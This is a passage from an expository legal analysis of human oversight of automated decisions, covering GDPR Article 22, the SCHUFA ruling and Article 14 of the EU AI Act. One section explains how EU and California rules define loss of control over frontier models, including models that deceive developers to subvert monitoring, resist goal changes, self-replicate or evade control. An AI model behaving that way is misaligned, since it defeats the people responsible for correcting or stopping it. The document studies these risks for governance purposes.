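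Whether the telephone call protects the claimant's dignity depends on what dignity requires. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong argument, that a human's presence is itself a sign of respect, from a weaker one, that the human must do something useful, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting them contest the decision. The call easily satisfies the strong argument, but it satisfies the weaker one only if someone with authority acts on what the claimant said. The weaker argument is more convincing here, because a claimant who discovers that the sympathetic official could never have changed anything may reasonably feel more insulted than someone who received a letter.

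The purposes can also conflict. Friction gives staff time to catch mistakes, but if every approval needs a signature too, it also delays rent money for people with valid claims. Protecting jobs puts the interests of the person in the loop ahead of those of the people the system decides about. Crootof and colleagues observe that saving doctors' jobs isn't worthwhile if the doctors' involvement injures more patients.

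Several of the roles people play in AI systems require no control over the outcome. A clerk can enter a claimant's answers without any say in the decision, and a caseworker can keep drawing a salary while approving every recommendation unread. Correction and resilience do require the power to change or stop something. A legislature that wants errors corrected but requires only that a person be involved may get a person in one of the other roles instead.

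### Loss of control over the most capable models

Most of the rules considered so far concern systems that an organisation uses for a particular task. Lawmakers have also begun to regulate the risk that people will lose control of the most capable general-purpose models, which many products build on.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), names "loss of control" as one of four risks that companies following it must consider. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as the danger that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, self-replication, and goals that do not match human intentions or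 values.

The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. The vendor of the benefits software is almost certainly not among them, though its product might run on one of their models.

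California took a different approach in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. The bill, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

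SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", a phrase the law does not define further. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

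The European definition concerns an ability that people have lost, while California's term "evading" describes something the model does. If a developer carelessly loses the ability to shut down a model that is behaving well, people have lost an ability under the European definition, but the model hasn't evaded anyone. If a model escapes its developer's monitoring and causes $2 million in damage before engineers stop it, the damage falls far short of California's threshold for a catastrophe, though the developer might still have to report the incident as deception.

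Neither definition treats a model as out of control merely because it works unsupervised. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) understand the autonomy of AI agents as a capacity to act "without external direction or control". They mainly have in mind agents that can choose and carry out a series of steps without guidance at each one, although read literally, the phrase would make every gain in machine autonomy a loss of human control. An agency could let such an agent decide 1,000 claims overnight and still be able to redirect it reliably in the morning. The agency would have given up control over each step but kept the ability that the European definition protects.

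The phrase also appears in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, and in some AI companies' safety policies. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes these uses and argues that policymakers still lack a shared and usable understanding of what the phrase means.

### Whose control?

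The European definition protects control by "humans" without specifying which ones. In practice, the developer is usually best placed to direct, modify or shut down a model. SB 53 names both the developer and the user, which seems to offer more protection to organisations such as the benefits agency.

But neither definition handles conflicts between developer and user well. Suppose the vendor's software runs on a large model, and the model's developer changes it so that it recommends refusing many more claims. The agency has lost some of its control over benefit decisions. But humans can still direct the model, since the developer has lost no control, and the model has not evaded the agency's control, since the developer took that control away. The definitions also have trouble when a user orders a model to help with a crime and it refuses, as its developer intended. The user has failed to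 control the model. It would be strange to call this a dangerous loss of control, though the words "developer or user" do not explain whose instructions should prevail.

Under SB 53, California mostly gets information. Developers send the state incident reports, and the largest ones also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These duties do not let the state's emergency office stop a model. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the definition does not cover harm from a model that the federal government was lawfully using, however great that harm is.

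A bill analysis for the California State Assembly describes a committee amendment that would have required developers to disclose whether they retained enough control over a model to shut it down in a critical incident. The enacted rules on transparency reports and safety frameworks require developers to describe how they respond to critical incidents, but not to disclose whether they can shut a model down.

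The public has the weakest position. Both regimes aim to protect people from disasters, but neither definition gives them a say in what a model does. The European Commission code does list "concentration of power" among the examples that companies should draw on when they identify further risks, while loss of control is on the shorter list of risks that every company following the code must consider. This is understandable, because it is easier for a company to test whether a model resists shutdown than whether the company has become too powerful. But a company with perfect control over a very capable model would eliminate the risk of losing control and make the concentration of power worse.

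### The button nobody may press

Suppose the benefits software has a stop button on every caseworker's screen. A caseworker sees the software recommend refusing 60 claims in an hour, all from people who have recently moved, and another program automatically sends the refusal letters. The agency's rules allow only the director to stop the system. The director has delegated that decision to a committee that meets on Thursdays and will not act without the vendor's advice.

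The agency has operational control in a purely technical sense, because the button works. The caseworker also has a corrective position in the causal sense, since pressing the button would prevent the refusals. But Baum and Laux hold that such a position becomes effective only with the necessary capacities, information and authority. The caseworker lacks the authority, and the committee that has it won't get the information until Thursday, so until then nobody can prevent the harm without breaking the rules.

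The European code uses the word "ability" without settling whether it includes permission. It should, at least where someone could lose their job for breaking the rules. Otherwise an organisation could satisfy a requirement of control by installing a button and forbidding everyone to use it. Permission alone is not enough either. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers and ignores the director's calls, the director is allowed to stop the software but has no means of doing so. The agency needs to give a particular person both the means and the permission, and to decide in advance how claimants will get their money while the system is off.

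### Good control for a bad purpose

In a second case, the agency's director wants to save money by refusing every claim that contains a minor mistake, because most people will not appeal. The agency has none of the problems from the first case. The software does exactly what the director wants, the stop button works, and caseworkers read every file before approving a refusal. The director understands the system thoroughly and accepts responsibility for it.

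The agency does well on every account of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven openly accept this consequence. They discuss a commander who, to gain an advantage, deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and the commander is plainly culpable. For them, meaningful control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

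One could try to avoid this result by stipulating that only good reasons count as relevant, but this would treat a dispute about justice as a dispute about control. Under that stipulation, the benefits system would fail the tracking requirement, because it responds to the director's wish to save money and not to the claimants' entitlement. Yet the director and the claimants disagree about whether the director may refuse people money that the law entitles them to, not about whether the software obeys the director.

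The director's control over the software still helps the claimants in this case, because the refusals trace back to someone who understood and intended them. Nobody can blame an inexplicable fault in the software, and a court would know whose policy to examine. But the claimants would also need a law that forbids the policy and a way to challenge it, since better control over the software would only help the director carry out the policy.

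## When a decision counts as made by a human

Much of European data protection law on automated decisions depends on whether a human took part in a particular decision, which is a narrower question than who controls the system. If the benefits agency's software refuses a claim by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts what the agency may do and gives the claimant certain rights. Those protections do not apply if a caseworker genuinely considered the claim. The agency therefore has a reason to involve a caseworker but ask as little of them as the law allows, and regulators and courts have had to decide how much involvement is enough.

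### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the company involved. In it, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. An automatic refusal of a benefit has a legal effect because it settles whether the agency owes the claimant money. An automatic reminder to send in a missing form would normally fall outside the article.

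The CJEU read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the word "right" suggests that people have to object first. The prohibition therefore also protects an agency's claimants, who may not know that the software exists.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The first exception does not apply to the benefits agency, which has no contract with its claimants. Consent is doubtful too, because someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse. In practice the agency needs a law that authorises automated refusals. If the decisions rely on health data or other especially sensitive information, as they would for a disability benefit, the agency also needs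 either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Even where an exception applies, the person can at least obtain human intervention from the organisation responsible for the processing, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 lists these safeguards only for the contract and consent exceptions. For decisions authorised by law, it requires "suitable measures" without specifying them, but the CJEU used recital 71 to conclude that these must include the same three safeguards, along with sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors. A national law that merely permitted the agency to automate refusals would not be enough.

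If a caseworker considers the claim before it is refused, Article 22 may not apply to the decision. A caseworker who reviews the claim after the refusal, at the claimant's request, is a safeguard under Article 22. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 set a similar standard for both kinds of involvement. Under them, the later reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the claimant has added.

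Schwemer and Koivisto, in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), doubt that legislators have thought through what human intervention achieves. They warn against assuming that people will correct machines simply because they are human. The 2018 guidelines address part of this concern by requiring the reviewer to have the power to change the decision and to make an effort, as well as to be present. They do not establish that such a reviewer will make better decisions, which is a question for experiments.

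### Origins in France

The rule is almost as old as data protection law. In January 1978, a French law barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

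The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 followed the weaker French rule. Its Article 15 covered decisions based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, added explicit consent as an exception, and named human intervention as a safeguard.

The weakness of the word "solely" was apparent before the directive passed. In its 1992 amended proposal, the European Commission explained that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. But the rule applied only where no human decided, so, read literally, it would not have covered a decision by an official who deferred to the computer in this way.

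### More than a token gesture

The 2018 guidelines were meant to close this gap. Under them, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators usually start from them.

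The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied such a test in a case brought by four Uber drivers, which Turki (2026) describes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. The drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems had flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome.

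Uber had to show what its reviewers knew and could do. The drivers did not have to prove that the reviewers were careless, which would have been nearly impossible from outside the company. By this standard, a signature on the benefits agency's refusal letter would be weak evidence. Records of the documents the caseworker opened, and of past cases in which caseworkers departed from a recommendation, would be much better evidence.

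The EDPS went further in its 2025 paper on human oversight, observing that a process becomes equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The researcher Ben Wagner has called this "quasi-automation". Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to provide effective oversight accordingly. This was advice about good practice, since the EDPS stated that the paper offered no legal interpretation. The presumption would still be a sensible rule of evidence, because the organisation can rebut it with its own records, which the claimant cannot see.

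### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

The SCHUFA case raised a different problem, because one company ran the machine and another appeared to make the decision. SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It compares a person with others who have similar characteristics to calculate a score, which is the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan. A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong.

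SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and added that its business partners made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

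The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be automated individual decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR. This applies when a credit agency automatically calculates a person's probability of repayment and a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

The judges began with the three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as those with legal effects, so they considered the term broad enough to include a calculated score. The score also rested solely on automated processing, since SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Its effect was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

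The judges' second argument for reading Article 22 broadly was that a narrow reading would leave a gap in the right to information. People subject to automated decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe it but generally would not have it, so each company could truthfully refer her to the other.

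The judgment made this kind of credit scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided one. That court had serious doubts that it did, partly because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU added that any national law authorising automated decisions must also comply with the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing.

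The phrase "draws strongly" is the least certain part of the ruling. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the conclusion that the score was a decision depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The CJEU did not say whether a score that settled 80 per cent of applications would also count as a decision. For this purpose, it may not matter whether banks follow a score because it is good or because they have stopped checking it, since the score is decisive either way.

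The CJEU thus focused on how much influence the machine had rather than on what the last person in the chain did. It did not examine how long a bank employee spent on OQ's application, or whether the employee was competent to assess it. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies within a single organisation. If the benefits agency runs the software itself, it both makes the decision and holds the information about how the system works, so the gap that worried the judges need not arise. Their broad reading of "decision" could still cover a recommendation that caseworkers almost always follow, but SCHUFA does not settle the point.

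### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also wanted an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

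The first change would probably matter less than it appears to, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, and permission "only where" certain conditions hold has much the same effect. The second would have clearer effects. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the amendments to past workplace cases. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a company that calls automation necessary. Under the proposal, that alternative would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the company's claim, so Uber could more easily have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers. The benefits agency would gain little, because it does not rely on the contract exception.

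EU governments in the Council soon retreated from the plan. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, noted that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. But a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) still discussed, in a recital, whether a decision can be necessary for a contract if a human could also take it. Such a recital could influence courts even if the article stayed the same. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the country chairing the talks, listed the main changes to the GDPR then under discussion and included none to Article 22.

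The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it that day in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that negotiations between the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had settled its position. In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees had largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. Until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

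### What regulators ask of the reviewer

An agency can interpret "authority and competence" in many ways. The most detailed official guidance on what a reviewer needs is in the EDPS's 2025 paper and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The EDPS supervises EU institutions, not national benefits agencies, and it describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a formal compliance test. An agency could satisfy every item and still break the law, but the checklist indicates what an honest attempt at review would involve.

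A reviewer's authority has to exist in practice as well as on paper. The checklist covers whether the job description expressly mentions the power to override the system, and whether operators can halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. An example in the 2025 paper is Poland's public employment service, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. The rules allowed advisers to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so, for fear of scrutiny from above.

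Competence includes knowledge of the subject and of the system's weaknesses. The EDPS recommends exercises based on known failures, and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's help. A caseworker who can no longer assess a claim unaided is poorly equipped to notice a bad recommendation. For information, the checklist includes a plain-language account of the system's logic or of its reasons in each case, scores that show how confident the system is, and the traceability of every decision to its grounds. A caseworker who sees only "refuse: high risk" cannot evaluate the reasons for the recommendation.

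The guidance on time is less exact. The EDPS says agencies should set a maximum workload for each shift and keep operators free of other tasks while they review. It sets no minimum review time, which is reasonable because some decisions take longer to check than others. The EDPS also warns that pressure to meet targets can take away the time the schedule allows for review. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many processed them without proper review under internal policies that prioritised volume.

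Under the checklist, organisations should also record and analyse every override and examine a sample of decisions, for instance 10 per cent. For decisions with legal effects, it suggests that more than one person review each case independently. Every benefit refusal has legal effects, so an agency that bought software to save staff time would need at least two reviewers for each one. That may be too much for routine claims, but the recommendation helps correct the assumption that a single click is a safeguard. The EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until its designers have fixed it.

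### Tests in other laws

Four other sets of rules define the human part differently, and they attach different consequences to it.

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a government that uses such systems has considerable influence over when the rules apply to it.

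The UK's definition resembles the European guidelines, but its consequences are milder. Organisations may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement as long as they inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain subject to stricter rules similar to the old ones.

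California's rules on automated decision-making technology, adopted under the state's consumer privacy law, contain the most concrete definition of human involvement. A human is involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that fails to meet any of these conditions is using the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. If it does so for decisions on matters such as lending, housing, employment or healthcare, it must notify people beforehand, give them access to information about how it used the technology, and let them opt out unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that offer an appeal to a human with power to overturn the decision. Companies already using the technology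 for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not cover public agencies.

The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal policy that has bound most federal departments since 2020. It covers systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding a caseworker. The department assesses the seriousness of a system's effects on a four-level scale. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

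The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps such as Uber. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Like the Canadian policy, it covers systems that "take or support" decisions. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also ensure that the people overseeing these systems have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and must protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Workers can demand an explanation and ask for a human review of important decisions, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks.

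People can use this last set of rights without proving that a machine acted alone. If a manager closes a driver's account on an algorithm's advice, the driver can ask for the reasons and a review without first showing how carefully the manager read the file.

### A refusal confirmed in one minute

Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim because of suspected fraud. The caseworker reads the recommendation and a two-line summary, does not open the claimant's documents, and confirms the refusal after one minute. The caseworker is well trained and free to disagree. The California rules and the Platform Work Directive do not apply to benefit claims, so the table includes hypothetical cases of an employee doing the same thing at a private lender and at a delivery platform.

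| Test | Did a human decide? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, under the 2018 guidelines | Probably not, since the caseworker did not consider the relevant data. | The refusal is unlawful unless legislation authorises it and provides safeguards. |
| SCHUFA | The recommendation may itself be the decision if refusals almost always follow it. | The same, whatever this caseworker did. |
| UK | Probably not. | The agency may refuse the claim this way but owes the claimant safeguards, with stricter limits if it used health data. |
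| California, at a lender | No, because the employee did not analyse the other relevant information. | The applicant has rights to notice and access, and to an opt-out or an appeal. |
| Canada | In form, yes. | The directive applies anyway; at the upper levels, the department must defend the click as a human's final decision. |
| Platform Work Directive, for a closed account | Uncertain, since the rule does not define what taking a decision involves. | The worker can demand reasons and a review in any case. |

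The minute alone does not decide the outcome under any of these tests. If the software recommended refusal because the claimant was 17 and the benefit starts at 18, a caseworker could check the date of birth in ten seconds and have considered everything that mattered. If the reason was suspected fraud, the caseworker had to weigh evidence that they did not open. A caseworker who studied the file for an hour but had orders never to reject a recommendation would still fail the European, British and Californian tests, because they had no authority to decide otherwise.

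The results differ more if the caseworker does the job properly. Suppose they spend 20 minutes on the file, with full authority, and still miss the old address that caused the software to flag the claim. Under the 2018 guidelines, a human has now made the decision. Unless a court extends SCHUFA to the recommendation itself, the claimant loses the right to human intervention under Article 22 and has to rely on whatever appeal ordinary administrative law provides. The UK safeguards and the Californian rights no longer apply, for the same reason. The Canadian directive and the platform worker's right to reasons and a review would still apply.

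A threshold based on human involvement therefore gives people the most rights where the reviewer did least. Careful people make mistakes too, especially when a machine has framed the case for them, which weakens the argument that a careful human decision needs no further check. The claimant with the old address needs a correction just as much after 20 minutes of review as after one. Rules that cover systems which merely support a decision protect that claimant better. They also spare the claimant a dispute about how the caseworker reviewed the case, which only the agency can see.

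## The duty of human oversight in the EU AI Act

The duty of human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act covers every high-risk system, including one that only recommends refusals to a caseworker. It applies regardless of who took a particular decision, so claimants keep its protection even if the caseworker read the file carefully. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits, so both the vendor and the agency in the running example will have duties once the rules apply.

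Article 14 mainly regulates design, obliging the vendor to build a system that people can oversee. Article 26(2) obliges the agency to assign suitable people to oversee it. Neither provision entitles the claimant to human review of the claim.

### Article 14 paragraph by paragraph

Under the first paragraph, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies or machines) can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A provider therefore cannot meet the requirement by having a second program monitor the first, though that may be useful. Testing before sale is also not enough if caseworkers cannot follow what the software is doing a year later.

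The second paragraph requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks from both the system's intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Suppose the vendor designed its fraud score to help the agency decide which claims to examine first. The vendor can easily foresee that a hurried agency will treat a high score as a reason to refuse a claim, so it has to plan for that use too. The Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, still apply, so the vendor cannot rely on a watchful caseworker instead of fixing a known fault.

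Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the third paragraph allows two types. The vendor can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or identify one for the agency to implement. For example, the vendor might program the software to hold each refusal until the caseworker has opened the claimant's documents, or state in the manual that caseworkers should open them. The paragraph does not expressly rank the two types, although adding an instruction to the manual costs less than building a software feature.

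The fourth paragraph lists five abilities. The vendor must supply the system in such a way that overseers have them, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | The caseworker knows that the software misjudges people who have moved, and can see a sudden rise in refusals. |
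| (b) remain aware of automation bias | The caseworker knows how easy it is to accept a recommendation because it is on the screen. |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | The caseworker knows that "high risk" means a claim resembles past fraud, not that this claimant has lied. |
| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The caseworker can reject a refusal or decide the claim by hand. |
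| (e) intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | The caseworker can stop the software before more letters go out. |

All five concern what the overseer is able to do. The paragraph does not oblige anyone to override a bad recommendation, or even to read it. The meaning of "safe state" is also less obvious outside a factory. If the benefits software releases monthly payments, stopping it is safe only if current recipients still get paid.

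The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the agency filmed its waiting room to catch people claiming under two names, two employees would have to check each match before the agency stopped a payment. (Other laws might forbid the filming altogether.)

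The requirement that two people verify a match does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A mistaken match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the safeguard where people most need it. The paragraph does not specify whether one person must still verify the match when the exception applies. Other articles partly fill this gap by forbidding the police to make decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match.

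### What the agency has to provide

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the benefits agency, competence would include knowing benefits law well enough to assess a claim without the software. Training would cover this product and its known faults. Caseworkers have authority if they can reject a recommendation without first persuading a manager.

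Support is the vaguest of the four. The provision does not mention time, so a caseworker with 200 claims to review in a day would have to argue that a smaller queue counts as support. That argument should succeed, because competence and authority are of little use to someone who has no time to apply them.

Legal writers disagree about whether the agency must also carry out the measures that the vendor assigns to it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that it need not. They argue that the general duty to follow the vendor's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and that the separate duty to monitor a system requires only passive observation, plus suspension if a risk appears. If they are right, the vendor could comply with Article 14 by describing excellent measures in a manual, and the agency could ignore those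 measures without breaching Article 26.

The Act supports a stricter reading. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate steps to follow those instructions. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), assumes in its guide to Article 14 that deployers must implement the measures. Otherwise, the second type of measure in Article 14(3) would protect nobody. The deploying agency would still have some freedom to organise its own resources under Article 26(3). If the manual set a limit of 40 reviews a day, the agency could perhaps hire a second reviewer instead, but it could not drop the safeguard.

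A breach of either article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine public bodies, so in some countries the vendor may risk a large fine while the agency risks none.

### How much oversight is enough

The Act does not define "effective". Oversight might count as effective if a competent caseworker could catch the system's errors, or only if caseworkers do catch them. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing 100 claims and the caseworkers correct 60 of the recommendations. The vendor could argue that oversight was effective because 60 people received their money, but the other 40 were still wrongly refused. Article 14 sets no error rate that would settle the matter, and its phrase "prevent or minimise" combines a demanding standard with a milder one.

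The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" is just as open to interpretation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes it to mean that a person need not always intervene before a decision takes effect. Whether someone must depends on the risk that remains after the provider's other precautions. The paper treats the double check on biometric matches as the only case in which Article 14 always requires such intervention.

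This is a fair reading of the words, but it gives the vendor considerable influence. The vendor assesses the remaining risk, and for a benefits system it also certifies its own compliance, without an outside assessor. It might decide that a monthly check of refusals is enough because a wrongly refused claimant can appeal and recover the money, but winning the appeal does not restore a flat the claimant lost in the meantime. Nannini and colleagues themselves consider after-the-fact review insufficient where irreversible effects leave an unacceptable risk. The national regulator could also reject the vendor's assessment, though perhaps only after the agency had used the system for some time.

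### Awareness of automation bias

The second of the five abilities is unusual in a statute because it refers to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Overseers are probably subject to other biases too, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The drafting history does not explain why legislators mentioned only automation bias.

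Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a possible rationale. A vendor trying to prevent over-reliance might display so many doubts and warnings that caseworkers begin to reject sound recommendations. Legislators may have considered this preferable to over-reliance, because a person who wrongly rejects a machine's advice still makes the decision. On this interpretation, the Act accepts some human error to preserve human autonomy. Claimants might object, because the autonomy preserved is the caseworker's, while the claimant bears the loss if the caseworker wrongly rejects a recommendation to pay.

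Over-reliance has many causes, including tiredness, heavy workloads, complicated tasks, poor training and badly designed screens. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and the working environment. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which is addressed to providers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this legal division of duties does not match the causes of the problem. They propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the "necessary" training and support under Article 26(2) include making overseers aware of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. This reading is plausible, but courts are not bound to accept it.

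Awareness is also a modest goal. A warning on every screen would inform caseworkers about automation bias but might not reduce it, while halving their queue might reduce it considerably without making them more aware of it. Read literally, Article 14(4)(b) favours the warning. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that vendors will treat the provision as a duty to notify, and argue that effective oversight requires measures that make the bias less likely. Their argument is more convincing, because a warning that caseworkers routinely dismiss does not help them oversee a system.

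Even so, a breach would be difficult to prove. If a claimant alleged that a caseworker approved a refusal only because the software had recommended it, that single decision would rarely establish a bias, because psychologists usually identify biases through experiments with many decisions. Re-enacting the work of a benefits office as an experiment would cost far too much for most lawsuits. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the only practicable evidence for now is expert testimony about the conditions in which people worked. An expert could examine what the agency had told its caseworkers about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. The claimant's case would depend on records that the vendor and agency keep.

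A court also needs some idea of what an unbiased decision would have been before it can call a decision biased. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring system treats its results as fair if the invitation rate for women is at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the overseer might reasonably see nothing wrong. The overseer also has to consider discrimination law, where European courts have relied more on context than on fixed percentages. If people can reasonably disagree about the right answer, it is hard to show that automation bias led the overseer away from it.

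A system on the high-risk list can also fall outside Article 14 if its provider declares that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only compares completed human decisions with earlier patterns. The vendor might sell a program that flags unusually generous decisions, and a caseworker who has approved a claim might see the flag and refuse the claim after all. Automation bias may well be the reason, but the program would not count as high-risk, so the law would not require the overseer's five abilities. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority reviews such a declaration before the product goes on sale. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the agency's main fraud software should remain within Article 14.

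Full compliance with Articles 14 and 26 would not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that, after the SCHUFA ruling, a recommendation may still determine the outcome even when the caseworker has been properly trained and warned.

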